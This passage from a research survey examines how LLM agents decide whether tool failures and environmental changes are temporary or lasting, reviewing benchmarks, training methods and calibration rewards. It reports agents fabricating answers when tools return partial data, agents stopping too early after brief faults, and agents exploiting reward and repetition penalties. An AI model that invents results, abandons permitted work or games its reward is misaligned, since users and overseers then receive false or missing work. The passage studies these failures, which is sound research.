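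When Wang, Lai and colleagues removed the change, scores rose by only 6 points on average, and GPT-6 Sol's score hardly moved. Much of the difficulty is therefore in learning the rule in the first place.

The agents also had to describe the rule just before the change and again at the end. In 36% of the relevant episodes they gave the same description both times, and GPT-6 Luna did so in 66%. The agents were better at noticing that a new factor mattered than that a familiar one now worked the other way. In 18% of episodes they identified the new factor but missed the reversal, and in 4% they identified the reversal but missed the new factor.

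When Wang, Lai and colleagues required the agents to test more cases, the average number of different tests rose from 34 to 54, but scores fell by 2 points. The choice of tests probably matters more than the number. Repeating a test from before the change shows whether the answer is still the same, just as retrying an abandoned tool shows whether it works again. Within each model, the agent tended to identify the change more accurately in episodes with more repeated tests, with a correlation of 0.37.

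Old evidence can also mislead agents. Most models did better when they could see all the cases they had already decided, but Qwen3.8-27B did worse. It also cut its own testing more than any other model did, and it may have relied on cases from before the change.

### When the agent's assumptions are wrong

In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) study agents that work by typing commands. They take a task that GPT-5.5 has solved, list the assumptions behind its solution and make one of them false. For example, a folder that the solution wrote to might become read-only. The goal stays the same, and they don't tell the agent about the change. They keep a modified task only if the old solution fails, an adapted one works and GPT-5.5 solves the modified task at least once.

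The modification is in place before the agent starts, so it contradicts what the agent expects from experience, not a pattern the agent saw earlier in the session.

On the easiest of three sets of tasks, the average success rate of seven models fell from 84% to 53% when the tasks were modified. Success on the original tasks did not reliably predict how well a model adapted. GPT-5.4-mini solved 95% of the original tasks and 62% of the modified ones, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 89% and 74%. GPT-5.5 fell from 97% to 75%.

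A modified task may simply be harder, so Singh and colleagues also ran a version in which the instructions disclosed the change but not how to deal with it. Disclosing the change recovered 72% of the lost success on average, so most of the loss came from not knowing about the change in advance, and the rest from the task's extra difficulty.

Models that recognised a change did not always revise their strategy. GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20 both recognised the change in about 80% of attempts, but GPT-5.5 revised its strategy in 78% of attempts and Grok 4.20 in only 47%. The weaker models more often repeated an approach that had already failed.

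More reasoning before each action helped some models. GPT-5.4-mini's success rate on the modified tasks rose from 42% at low reasoning effort to 62% at high effort. Kimi-2.6 did best at medium effort and slightly worse at high.

### Temporary and permanent faults

The tests so far do not require the agent to tell a temporary problem from a lasting one. ToolMaze, by Zhu and colleagues, comes closer, because the same error can mean that one call failed or that the tool is lost for the rest of the task. Some of its faults are visible and return an error, while others are silent and return a plausible but wrong result.

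The researchers tested nine models on 400 tasks, running each task without a fault and with every combination of these features. The table shows the average share of faults that agents recovered from when the prompt warned them that tools might fail.

| | Transient fault | Permanent fault |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | 81% | 38% |
| Silent | 28% | 18% |

Under-reaction may explain part of the gap between 81% and 38%, since some agents kept retrying tools that would never work again. But permanent faults also require an agent to find another way to do the task, and it could fail at that even after judging the fault correctly.

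ToolMaze also requires less judgment about persistence than it seems to. A transient fault always clears after one call, so a second failure proves that the fault is permanent. An agent can therefore retry once and then switch, without estimating how common permanent faults are. The test also hardly penalises over-reaction, because finding another route counts as a recovery. An agent that abandoned every tool at its first error could score well wherever an alternative existed.

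The warning in the prompt helped most with transient faults. When faults were visible, it raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate from 49% to 76% for transient faults, about the same as with no fault, but only from 27% to 40% for permanent ones. Model size helped less with recovery than with ordinary tasks. Among six open models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with 18 more percentage points of success on fault-free tasks but only 5 more points of recovery.

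In newer ToolMaze results from November 2026, Woo and colleagues repeated the error in a new user message, added a sentence on whether to retry, correct the call or stop, and left the failed call in the record. When faults were visible, this raised success by 14 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 11 points for models with 32 to 70 billion. The added sentence gives the agent part of the diagnosis. A program given the exact fault type as input did better still, which suggests that diagnosing the fault is a large part of the problem.

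### How often faults last

The right response to a first failure depends on how often failures are lasting. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe et al., 2026) estimates this from public reports about tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. A language model classified 57,240 discussions of problems and code changes from 1,774 open-source projects. Of the 13,824 faults whose type and persistence it could determine, 91.3% were permanent, 8.0% came and went, and 0.75% were transient.

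An agent should not use 91% as its base rate, because people tend to report faults that persist and that they can reproduce, and few report a timeout that clears on the next attempt. The shop that recorded only falls lasting at least five days had the same problem.

These reports could greatly overstate the share of faults that are permanent. In them, permanent faults outnumber transient ones by 121 to 1. If a permanent fault were 500 times as likely as a transient one to lead to a report, the true odds would be 121 to 500, and only about a fifth of faults would be permanent, leaving aside those that come and go. Nobody knows the real factor, so Iannillo and colleagues describe their mix of faults as a stress test.

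They then injected faults in these proportions into 25 tasks, using two of OpenAI's open models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, in three software frameworks. The average task-completion score fell from 8.1 to 3.2 out of 10, and the larger model did not keep a detectably larger share of its normal score.

Much of this fall is weak evidence of how well the agents adapt, because a permanent fault affected every later call to every tool. In many runs, the agent could do little except report the problem, which earned no credit. One agent scored zero after telling the user that its map search was unavailable and offering to try another approach.

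Agents called a different tool after 57% of failures, made no further calls after 22% and retried the same tool after 21%. These rates varied widely by framework. In one, agents switched tools after 68% of failures, and in another they made no further calls after 49%.

One framework also records the model's reasoning. Iannillo and colleagues examined traces from the larger model, which typically attributed a failure to using the wrong format, then tried again with a small variation or switched to a similar tool. It did not distinguish permanent errors from transient ones in any of these traces. The researchers conclude that agents treat every failure as potentially transient.

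That conclusion seems too strong. The traces come from one model in one framework, and agents switched or stopped far more often than they retried. The model mostly seems to have treated failures as errors in its own request, rather than as temporary or permanent faults in the tool. That is a reasonable first guess when the tool has never worked for the agent, and permanent faults in this study usually began with the first call. Only 9 of the 1,905 faults that occurred were transient or intermittent, so the study cannot show how agents handle those.

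### Made-up answers

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) includes more transient faults and also checks whether the agent's final answer is true. Its test, RetryRealistic, uses real files and databases and a local web server. A transient fault, such as a timeout, has a 50% chance of clearing at each retry, and a persistent fault never clears. A failed retry is therefore evidence, but not proof, that the fault is persistent. If half of all faults were persistent, the probability that a fault is persistent would be 0.67 after one failed retry, 0.80 after two and 0.89 after three.

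The researchers ran two Llama 3.1 models, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 30 tasks, for a total of 2,100 runs with a fault. The table gives the combined results for seven of the nine kinds of fault.

| Fault | Persistence | Correct answer | Made-up answer | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | Transient | 60% | 15% | 25% |
| Network error | Transient | 58% | 14% | 28% |
| Database locked | Transient | 55% | 6% | 39% |
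| File or data not found | Persistent | 59% | 11% | 30% |
| Login required | Persistent | 33% | 13% | 53% |
| Permission denied | Persistent | 7% | 15% | 78% |
| Only part of the data returned | Persistent | 40% | 38% | 22% |

A fault's persistence alone explains little of this pattern. Agents coped with missing data, a persistent fault, as well as they did with timeouts. They made up answers most often when a tool returned incomplete data without an error. In one run, a tool returned half the rows of a sales table, and the agent reported total revenue of 32,000 instead of 48,750. Misjudging how long a fault will last can't explain such errors, because the agent hasn't noticed the fault.

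A controlled comparison by Kaynar and colleagues supports this explanation. They kept the task, the tool and the moment of failure the same and varied only what the tool returned. Agents made up answers in 35% of runs when the tool returned partial data and in 16% when it returned a plain refusal.

When faults persisted, agents that retried more made up answers less often but were also correct less often. Those that repeated a visibly failing call at most once made up an answer in 21% of runs and were correct in 45%. Those that repeated it three or more times made up an answer in 7% and were correct in 11%. This doesn't show that retrying causes either result, because the hardest faults probably lead to both more retries and fewer correct answers.

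Instructing agents to report missing data and never invent a value reduced made-up answers from 17% to 14% overall. This did not help when the data were incomplete, since an agent that treats its data as complete has nothing to report. Removing the agents' step-by-step reasoning raised made-up answers to 26%.

The most effective remedy combined a second, stronger model that monitored the agent with automatic checks of the final answer. The monitor's instructions distinguished faults by whether they were likely to last, recommending one or two retries after a timeout and none after a refusal. Correct answers rose from 46% to 56%, and made-up answers fell from 17% to 11%. The experiment doesn't show how much of this improvement came from the advice on retries and how much from the rest of the monitoring.

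### How little the tests show about over-reaction

Across these studies, agents often kept using a choice, tool or rule that no longer worked. This is good evidence that agents under-react to change, but only some of the under-reaction comes from misjudging how long a change will last. In other cases, the agent did not notice the change, or noticed it but failed to find an alternative. Over-reaction could be just as common, but most of the scores would not show it.

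| Test | Most capable models tested | Transient changes | Effect of over-reaction on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal learning, Wang and colleagues | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash | Some, with random phases | Mixed into total wins |
| Tool groups, Ye | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 | Broken groups may recover after 25 turns or more | None from leaving a group at its first failure |
| AdaExploreBench, Wang, Lai and colleagues | Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-6 Sol | None | Not measured |
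| Terminal tasks, Singh and colleagues | GPT-5.5, Kimi-2.6 | None | Not measured |
| ToolMaze, Zhu and colleagues | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Half of the faults | Small, since switching counts as recovery |
| MCP faults, Iannillo and colleagues | gpt-oss-120B | Almost none | Not measured |
| RetryRealistic, Kaynar and colleagues | DeepSeek-V4, Claude Haiku 4.5 | Three of nine kinds of fault | Mixed into honest failures |

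These failure rates may be out of date, because newer models have replaced most of those in the table and none of the tests includes the strongest models available in December 2026. AdaExploreBench includes the most recent models, and even its best performers did worse when the rule changed.

Woo and colleagues measured what models do straight after an error, and their results are the clearest sign of over-reaction. When the error was transient, such as a dropped connection, the right action in their controlled tasks was to repeat the call. Five of six open models with 7 to 35 billion parameters did so in at most 37% of cases, and one of them never did. Some of these models may have misunderstood the error rather than concluded that the fault would last, but the result is the same as over-reaction. Larger models may behave differently.

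In RetryRealistic, agents gave up honestly in 25% of runs with timeouts and 39% of runs with locked databases. Three retries would have cleared 87.5% of such faults, so some of these agents probably stopped too early. Others may have failed for reasons unrelated to the fault, and the published results do not separate the two groups.

Long business simulations, such as those where an LLM agent is a company's chief financial officer, are closer to the shop's problem because markets can fall and recover while the agent is in charge. But researchers can't tell from the final balance which mistake the agent made. It may have run out of money because it cut spending too late, cut too deeply in a brief downturn, or lost track of its own orders, as the café's agent in Stockholm may have done. To separate these causes, researchers would have to run the same downturn twice, once as a brief dip and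 once as a lasting fall.

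## Training LLM agents to judge persistence

Ye's most successful prompt told agents to stop using a tool as soon as it failed, which worked because every failure in that test was lasting. Training can also teach agents to assume that failures will last, without an explicit instruction. A model trained on many episodes learns how often changes last in those episodes, and may then apply that base rate in other settings.

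### How a model absorbs a base rate

In *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions*, Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023) trained small neural networks to predict sequences of 0s and 1s. The chance of a 1 stayed the same for a while and then jumped to a new value, with nothing to mark the jump.

Let τ be one possible process, including its change points, and ψ(τ) the share of training sequences that come from it. Over the whole training set, the probability of a sequence x is

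ξ(x) = Σ ψ(τ) × τ(x)

Training penalises a network by −log of the probability it gave to each symbol that occurred. If ξ(x) is the probability of sequence x under the training mix, a network that assigns a different probability ρ(x) has a higher average penalty than one that assigns ξ(x). The difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between ξ and ρ, which is zero only if the two are identical. The ideal network is therefore a Bayesian forecaster whose prior is the training mix.

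The trained networks came close to this ideal, and the best of them nearly matched exact Bayesian methods on new sequences from the same source as the training data. When change points came at fixed intervals, the networks learned to anticipate them. But when change points followed a pattern not used in training, good predictions were no longer guaranteed. For one training pattern, the networks that fitted it best seemed to perform worst on a new one.

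A wrong base rate would be expensive in the shop. Suppose an agent was trained on falls of which 70% were lasting, but only 30% of the shop's falls are. If it has learned the five-day half-life correctly, its probability that a fall is lasting starts at 0.70 and passes 0.75 within two days, when the correct probability is about 0.36. Under the one-shot rule, it would cancel about 12 days too early and lose about 31 per fall on average.

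If the agent reports its probability, someone who knows both base rates can correct it by multiplying the odds by

[π/(1 − π)] / [π′/(1 − π′)]

where π is the base rate in the shop and π′ the one in training. Here the factor is 9/49. On day 5 the agent's odds are 14 to 3, and the correction brings them down to 6 to 7, or a probability of 0.46.

LLM agents differ from these networks because they learn from far more varied text and then often from rewards for completed tasks. The result therefore gives reason to expect that LLM agents learn base rates too, but it does not measure those rates. It also suggests that training on tests such as AdaExploreBench, where every change is lasting, is risky because an agent could score well by learning that changes never reverse.

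### When a model uses the evidence in front of it

A model can draw on what it learned in training or on what it reads in its prompt. In *An Evolutionary Perspective on Modes of Learning in Transformers*, Ku, Griffiths and Chan (2025) studied which of these a small model comes to rely on. They varied how often the right answers changed during training and how reliable the examples in each prompt were. Then they gave the model prompts that contradicted what it had learned in training.

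The model generally learned to rely on its weights when training conditions were stable, and on the prompt when conditions changed and examples were reliable. An agent trained only with tools that always work may therefore underreact to a run of failures. The model's preference could also shift during training, from the prompt to its weights in one task and the reverse in another, so the same training data could produce different habits depending on when training stopped.

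Qin, Jiang and Zhu (2026), in *Learning to Adapt*, analysed prompts where the rule linking inputs to outputs drifts between examples. They studied linear attention, a simplified version of the mechanism that language models use to combine earlier text. A standard form gives old and new examples equal weight. A gated version multiplies each example's weight by λ, which is at most 1, at every further step. With λ = 0.9, an example from ten steps ago counts about a third as much as the latest one. Qin and colleagues prove that gating reduces errors when the rule drifts. *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters* (2025) likewise describes LLMs' prediction updates as Bayesian filtering that discounts old evidence.

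Forgetting old evidence helps a model follow a lasting change, but can hurt after a temporary one, when that evidence becomes relevant again. With a fixed λ, the model also forgets at the same rate whether conditions have been steady for months or changed yesterday.

### Separating volatility from noise

*Voltic* (Hejabi, Dehghani and Piray, 2026) presents a memory that adjusts how strongly each new observation overwrites its contents. In the simplest case, the strength of the update is the gain in Muth's rule, P / (P + s), where s is the variance of the noise and P is the uncertainty before the observation, including an allowance v for recent change. Unlike in Muth's rule, the model learns to set v and s from the text it is reading. If P and s are both 2, the gain is 0.5. Raising v by 3 increases the gain to 0.71, while raising s by 3 reduces it to 0.29. Both changes add the same amount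 to the total uncertainty, so a model that tracked only the total could not determine whether to raise or lower the gain.

To test the memory, Hejabi and colleagues showed models many keys, each three times with a value, and then asked for the current value. In one condition, the true value had a 30% chance of changing before each of the last two showings. In another, each value shown had a 25% chance of being wrong. A third condition combined the two. The table compares the better of two versions of Voltic with its strongest alternative. It also gives the best possible score, calculated by assuming that wrong values rarely coincide.

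| Condition | Best possible | Voltic | Strongest rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values change | 100% | 99.5% | 87.1% |
| Showings can be wrong | 89% | 88.3% | 85.6% |
| Both | 75% | 72.9% | 70.9% |

Voltic did well in all three conditions, but a model can get the best possible score in the combined condition without separating change from noise. The latest showing is always the best answer, and repeating it scores 75%. For example, when the first two showings agree and the third differs, there is a 47% chance that the third is right and a 37% chance that the old value still holds.

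The changes in these tasks are also designed never to reverse, so they don't involve judging whether a change will last. Hejabi and colleagues trained language models with only 45 million parameters, and the models' average scores on eight reasoning tasks differed by about one point across designs.

### Episodes with a known right response

Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BENCH2ROBUST*, trained agents directly on the choice between retrying, switching and stopping. Their framework adds faults to existing tests of customer service and tool use. Each training episode is one of three types:

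1. Retrying works. No tool is permanently blocked, though calls can still fail by chance.
2. The agent must switch. One tool stays blocked for the whole episode, but another can do the same job.
3. Nothing works. Every route to completing the task is blocked, so the agent should stop and hand the task to a person.

Chen and colleagues decide in advance whether retrying can succeed, which separates the quality of a decision from luck. If faults cleared at random, an agent that always retried would sometimes appear to have made a good decision.

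Each call to an unblocked tool has a 60% chance of a normal result, a 26% chance of a visible failure (such as a timeout or an expired login), and a 14% chance of returning incomplete, outdated or wrong data without warning. Chen and colleagues meant this as a severe test, not an estimate of real fault rates. They ran seven models on ten sets of tasks, and performance fell in 69 of the 70 combinations, by up to 46.7 percentage points.

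Harder episodes became more common over the five phases of training. To show the effect on the base rate, the last column of the table gives the probability that a tool with one substitute is blocked, given a single visible failure and assuming a blocked call looks like any other failed call.

| Phase | Retrying works | Must switch | Nothing works | Probability of a block after one failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
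| 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 80% | 20% | 0% | 30% |
| 3 | 60% | 40% | 0% | 49% |
| 4 | 40% | 50% | 10% | 67% |
| 5 | 30% | 45% | 25% | 78% |

The right interpretation of the same timeout therefore changes during training, and an agent that stopped after phase 2 would have good reason to retry more often than one that finished phase 5. Neither base rate comes from real services. Chance faults also hit the same tool at most twice in a row, so a third consecutive failure shows that the tool is blocked, and an agent could learn to count failures instead of estimating persistence.

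### The reward and the missing credit for stopping

Chen and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes the actions that earned more reward more likely. A completed task earned

max(0.3, 1 − 0.02 × (turns beyond 12)) × r

and an unfinished one earned

0.3 × (share of required actions completed) × r

The factor r is normally 1, but it falls to 0.5 if the agent makes the same call three times and to 0 if it makes the call four times. An agent that finishes in 17 turns without such repeats earns 0.9, and one that fails after half the required actions earns 0.15.

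An agent that correctly stops in an impossible episode earns only this partial credit, the same as one that keeps trying other calls until time runs out. Suppose an agent has completed half the required actions and is 90% sure that nothing will work. Stopping earns 0.15. If continuing would earn 0.8 whenever a route exists, its expected reward is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.15, or about 0.22. As long as the agent avoids repeating itself, continuing has the higher expected reward however small the chance of success.

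Chen and colleagues left out a reward for stopping because the original tests give no credit for it on impossible tasks, and because an added reward might encourage agents to give up too soon. This is a real risk. Suppose finishing earned 1, stopping correctly earned R, and everything else earned nothing. If the agent finishes a share s of the tasks that are possible, it does best to stop when its probability that nothing works exceeds

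s / (s + R)

With s = 0.4 and R = 1, the threshold is only 0.29, so a weak agent would learn to abandon tasks that were probably possible. Reducing R to 0.13 would raise the threshold to about 0.75.

The agents had a written instruction to hand over a task after exhausting the alternatives. They did so in 23.7% of episodes before training included impossible episodes, and in 33.3% in later phases. This increase does not show whether they stopped in the right episodes, and the final evaluation contained only possible tasks. The study therefore provides evidence about retrying and switching, but does not establish that the agents learned when to stop.

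### A memory of recovery rates

Chen and colleagues also gave the agent a memory, a block of text in its instructions that records how often it went on to complete the task after each type of error from each tool. They represent the probability of success as a Beta distribution, a standard way to express uncertainty about a probability. The distribution has two counts, α for successes and β for failures, and its average is α/(α + β). If both counts start at 1 and the agent then completes the task in six of eight episodes, the estimate is 7/10.

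This is a success rate, not the probability that a fault will clear. It can be low because the fault usually lasts, because the tasks are hard or because the agent has handled the fault badly. The memory also has success rates for switching between particular tools, each based on only 6 to 20 cases. It also lists which tools can replace each other and gives general rules, such as retrying at least once before doing anything else.

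The main experiment used Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on retail customer-service tasks. The table shows the share of 402 tasks outside the training set that the agent completed. In the last column, the agent had five extra tools that could replace others.

| Version | No faults | Faults, original tools | Faults, extra tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 64.3% | 20.1% | 31.9% |
| After reinforcement learning | 64.5% | 26.4% | 38.8% |
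| Memory alone | 65.3% | 36.9% | 43.6% |
| Both | 63.9% | 40.8% | 45.5% |

The memory helped much more than the training and required no change to the model. Even with the memory, training still added about four points with the original tools. But each trained model comes from a single training run, so another run might give a larger or smaller gain.

Most of the memory's benefit came from its rules and list of substitutes rather than its initial recovery rates. In a test on all 1,339 retail tasks, including those used for training, the base model completed 23.2%. Adding only fixed recovery rates raised this to 24.9%, while adding the rules and the list, with all recovery rates set to the same value, raised it to 33.7%. When the agent could update those identical rates after each episode, it completed 40.8%, close to the 41.6% for the full memory with updating. Learning from recent outcomes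 therefore mattered more than starting with good estimates. The updates relied on the test's score for whether each task had succeeded, which an agent in real use may not get.

The training carried over only weakly to other kinds of work. Without the memory, the trained agent gained 2.7 points on airline tasks and 1.5 on a separate test of tool use, and its gain on telecom tasks was too small to distinguish from chance.

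### Learning from recoveries and errors

Fine-tuning on examples is a more direct way to teach recovery. *PALADIN* (Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues, 2025) inserted faults into records of agents using tools, cut each record at the fault and had GPT-5 write a recovery. It then trained models to imitate more than 50,000 of the resulting records, with extra weight on the recovery steps. When a tool fails, the agent also looks up the most similar of about 55 stored failures and follows the advice attached to it.

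With Google's Gemma 3 12B, the agent recovered from 90% of failures, up from 24%. Without the lookup it recovered from 61%, so training accounted for much of the gain but not all of it. GPT-5 also simulated the tools and graded the results, so the trained agents may have learned to retry when GPT-5 would. The experiment doesn't show how well that works for real faults.

Ordinary reinforcement learning can be poor at teaching models to recover from errors. GRPO, a common method, has the model attempt a task several times and reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. If all the attempts fail equally, the model learns nothing from them. In *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) instead take each failed tool call, add an error message and have the model retry several times from that point. Some of these retries usually succeed, which gives the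 model something to learn from.

The 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 scored 46.75% on a test of multi-step tool use after training with this method, compared with 42.75% after ordinary GRPO and 28.75% with neither. The advantage remained when both methods had the same number of training updates. The score fell to 44% when every failure produced the same generic error message, so informative messages seem to matter.

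However, the failures in this training are the model's own mistakes, such as a missing parameter. A second model compares the failed call with the correct one and writes a message about the difference. The right response is therefore always to correct the call, never to wait for a fault to clear. This suits an agent that makes many mistakes of its own, but an agent trained only this way might respond to a real outage by rewriting a correct request, much as the model in Iannillo and colleagues' traces did.

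### Rewards for calibrated confidence

Another approach is to train the agent to state how sure it is. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) reports that ordinary reinforcement learning makes language models' confidence less accurate, because a reward for correct answers doesn't penalise confident guesses. The proposed reward is

R = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and q is the model's stated confidence. If the answer is correct with probability p, the expected reward is p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q². This is highest at q = p, where it equals p². The model therefore does best by stating its true confidence and by choosing the answer most likely to be correct.

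When a fall in the shop has lasted ten days, the right answer to "Will this last?" is yes, with confidence 0.63. That answer earns 0.40 on average, while answering yes with certainty earns 0.26.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the penalty must have a limit. A logarithmic penalty also rewards honest confidence, but it has no limit, so a deliberately wrong answer can get a higher reward than the model's best answer. If the model has an even chance of being right, its best answer has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, using natural logarithms. A deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence gets 0. Under the squared penalty, the best answer has an expected reward of 0.25.

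*Beyond Binary Rewards* found that this training substantially improved calibration, even on unfamiliar kinds of question, while accuracy stayed high. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) applies the idea to agents that use tools. It points out that correct and wrong answers get the same reward when the model states no confidence in them, and proposes a version that always rewards correct answers more. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found that models exploit some confidence rewards on practical datasets, so the exact formula matters.

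An agent that is perfectly calibrated on training episodes in which 70% of changes last can still be badly overconfident in the shop, because the base rates differ. Calibration also doesn't determine how the agent should act on its probability. An agent that receives a reward of 1 for each correct choice about the contract and 0 for each wrong one will learn to cancel once p passes 0.5, after about six days. At that point, half of the falls still under way are transient, so cancelling loses 20 per fall on average. To learn the right threshold of 0.75, the agent needs rewards in proportion to the real gain of 20 and loss of 60. Alternatively, the agent could report p, and a simple program could compare it with 0.75.

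### A detector outside the model

A separate program can also calculate the probability and pass it to the model. In the shop, the program could run CUSUM on daily sales, apply the formula for persistence and report that the fall began ten days ago and has a 63% chance of lasting. The shop could then correct the base rate without retraining the model.

*ARCADE* (2025) similarly calculates the probability that a robot's dynamics have just changed and uses it to decide how far to discount old data, so an uncertain change causes only a partial adjustment. For LLM-based systems, *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes change-point detection that also covers the tools. It adds that after an alarm, guarantees about the model's calibration may not hold until someone re-establishes them under the new conditions.

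Neither work shows that an LLM agent makes better decisions when it receives such a probability. The closest evidence comes from Chen and colleagues' memory, in which fixed recovery rates alone added only 1.7 points. A probability may be of little use to an agent that doesn't know what alternatives it has. It is also unclear whether a separate program is better than training the model itself. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) calls for comparing the two with the same data, model and computing budget.

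### When recovery advice does harm

Giving an agent advice takes fewer resources than training it, but the advice can push it into a mistake. In *AgentFaultBench*, Gupta (2026) gave agents tasks in a private installation of GitLab, a service for managing software projects. The agents had to read some files, create one issue, write a report and check the result. If an agent tried to finish too early, it received one of two messages. The neutral message told it to take one more turn. The guided message listed the unfinished steps and ended, "If any required step remains blocked, report incomplete."

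The main comparison was planned to include 1,944 runs with three older OpenAI models. With guidance, the success rate was 8.33 percentage points lower than with the neutral message for GPT-4o mini, the same for GPT-4.1 mini, and 1.06 points higher for GPT-4.1. The results for GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 are inconclusive because some runs didn't finish.

GPT-4o mini succeeded with the neutral message but failed with guidance in 20 cases. In all of them, it met a rate limit that lasted one or five seconds, made no further calls although it still had its tools, and reported that the task was incomplete because of the limit. The instruction to report incomplete work may have caused this over-reaction to a transient fault, but Gupta could not separate the effect of that sentence from the rest of the message. A newer model, GPT-6.1 Sol, had a similar problem in a separate experiment, where guidance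 produced 17 losses and no gains. All the losses occurred during bursts of server errors.

A revised system combined automatic recovery with advice on the next step and information about which actions had taken effect. On six related tasks, GPT-4o mini reached the correct final state in 161 of 192 runs, compared with 142 when it received a neutral message instead. In an earlier experiment with the revised system, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 did not measurably improve, because they already completed every recoverable case whose outcome was known.

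### Training for irreversible actions

In Bench2Robust, a call that visibly fails never takes effect, so retrying it can't repeat a payment or an order. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this simplification. Training therefore rewards retrying after a timeout without ever showing the agent a case where the first attempt went through. An agent that keeps this habit in a real payment system could make duplicate payments.

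The reward also doesn't depend on whether the agent can undo a mistake. An agent that fails after reading the wrong record can get the same reward as one that fails after cancelling the wrong order. The only specific protection is a rule in the memory that the agent must confirm every required detail from tool results before any irreversible action. The published results don't show how much that rule helps.

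Gupta's system puts some safeguards outside the model. A program between the agent and GitLab checks permissions, records which actions took effect and prevents duplicate changes. For actions that are hard to undo, this seems safer than relying on the model's learned behavior, because the program applies the same checks however the model judges the fault.

### Signs that training has gone wrong

An agent that has learned the wrong base rate gives odds that are wrong by the same factor throughout a fall. In the earlier example, on the first day the agent gives a probability of 0.70 that the fall is lasting, when 30% of falls are. On day 5 it gives 0.82, when 46% of the falls still under way are lasting. Its odds are too high by a factor of 49/9 each time. If it had instead learned the wrong half-life, the error would grow as the fall continued. Developers can therefore tell which assumption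 to correct by comparing forecasts with outcomes at several points in a fall.

Constant retrying shows up as repeated calls and long episodes that seldom succeed. Chen and colleagues saw an extreme case when they removed a constraint that keeps the trained model close to the original. Training collapsed within 25 to 30 rounds, with repetition rates above 80%. Their reward penalises only identical calls, so an agent could avoid both the penalty and detection by a count of exact repeats if it made small changes to a request that will never work.

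An agent that stops too readily makes few calls after a fault and reports failure on tasks that were possible. Its reports may be honest, as GPT-4o mini's were, so a check for made-up answers would not reveal the problem. Chen and colleagues also watched for this and ended the last phase of training if agents kept handing over too many tasks.

Too much caution can also make an agent complete less work, or process more text and take more steps to complete the same work. The version of Bench2Robust with both training and memory completed about as many fault-free tasks as the base model, but processed 19% more text. With faults, it processed 67% more. PALADIN's version of Gemma took about 3.2 steps per task instead of 2.1. This extra work is acceptable when it prevents failures, but a success rate alone does not measure it.

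## Testing whether an agent tells transient from lasting change

An agent can get a perfect score on a test of adaptation without judging how long changes will last if the changes are all transient or all lasting. Suppose the shop's supply contract has 115 days left when sales fall, and cancelling it saves 0.2 for each remaining day if the fall is lasting. In a test with only lasting falls, an agent that always cancels on the first day gains 23 each time, which is the best possible result. In a test with only transient falls, the same agent loses 60 each time, and an agent that never reacts gets the top score.

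An agent may handle each kind of change alone but fail when it has to tell them apart, so testing the two separately isn't enough either. Toh and colleagues tested agents with transient random timeouts and with lasting changes to tool names, which were reassigned. Claude Sonnet 5 completed all its episodes under either condition alone, but none when the test combined both with a time limit. The time limit explains some of the failures, since the model completed only 70% of episodes under that limit alone.

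### The same surprise with two meanings

Psychologists can separate surprise from persistence by giving people equally large and equally common surprises in two conditions and varying only whether the underlying change lasts.

d'Acremont and Bossaerts, in *Neural Mechanisms Behind Identification of Leptokurtic Noise and Adaptive Behavioral Response*, had 31 students and staff at the California Institute of Technology steer a robot after a target that moved around a circle. After each move, the participant chose what fraction of the gap the robot should close. The closer the robot came to the target's next position, the better the chance of a payment. The target followed two equations:

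position = x + ε
next x = x + ξ

Here x is the lasting part of the position, ε is noise that affects only one round, and ξ is a permanent shift. One of the two random terms, ε or ξ, always had a standard deviation of 0.25 radians. The other usually did too, but in 15% of rounds its standard deviation was 2 radians, about a third of the circle. Big jumps were permanent when this second term was ξ and lasted one round when it was ε. Unexpected jumps were equally large and frequent in both conditions.

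The participants correctly closed more of the gap after permanent jumps than after temporary ones, but they still under-reacted to permanent jumps and over-reacted to temporary ones. Their errors exceeded those of a Bayes-optimal player by an average of 0.79 radians in the temporary condition and 0.47 in the permanent one. Their responses to permanent jumps settled after about 80 rounds, but their responses to temporary jumps took several hundred rounds to approach the optimum.

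In Nassar and colleagues' cannon experiment, 39 people played 240 rounds in each of two conditions, and the rare event had a 14% chance per round in both. In a regression on the shield movements, surprise alone had a coefficient of 0.03, indistinguishable from zero, while the term for opposite effects of surprise in the two conditions had a coefficient of 0.71. Anyone who pooled the rounds from both conditions would have concluded that surprise hardly affected learning.

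*Fluctuations in arousal reflect latent state transitions that facilitate behavioural optimization* (Li, Marble and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer version of the task, in which people predicted colours on a colour wheel. Their predictions were off by 36.8° on average when the surprises were change points and by 41.7° when they were outliers. The average colour also drifted in the outlier condition, which may have made the task harder, so the difference doesn't prove that people handle outliers worse. A test needs a reference agent to show how well anyone could have done.

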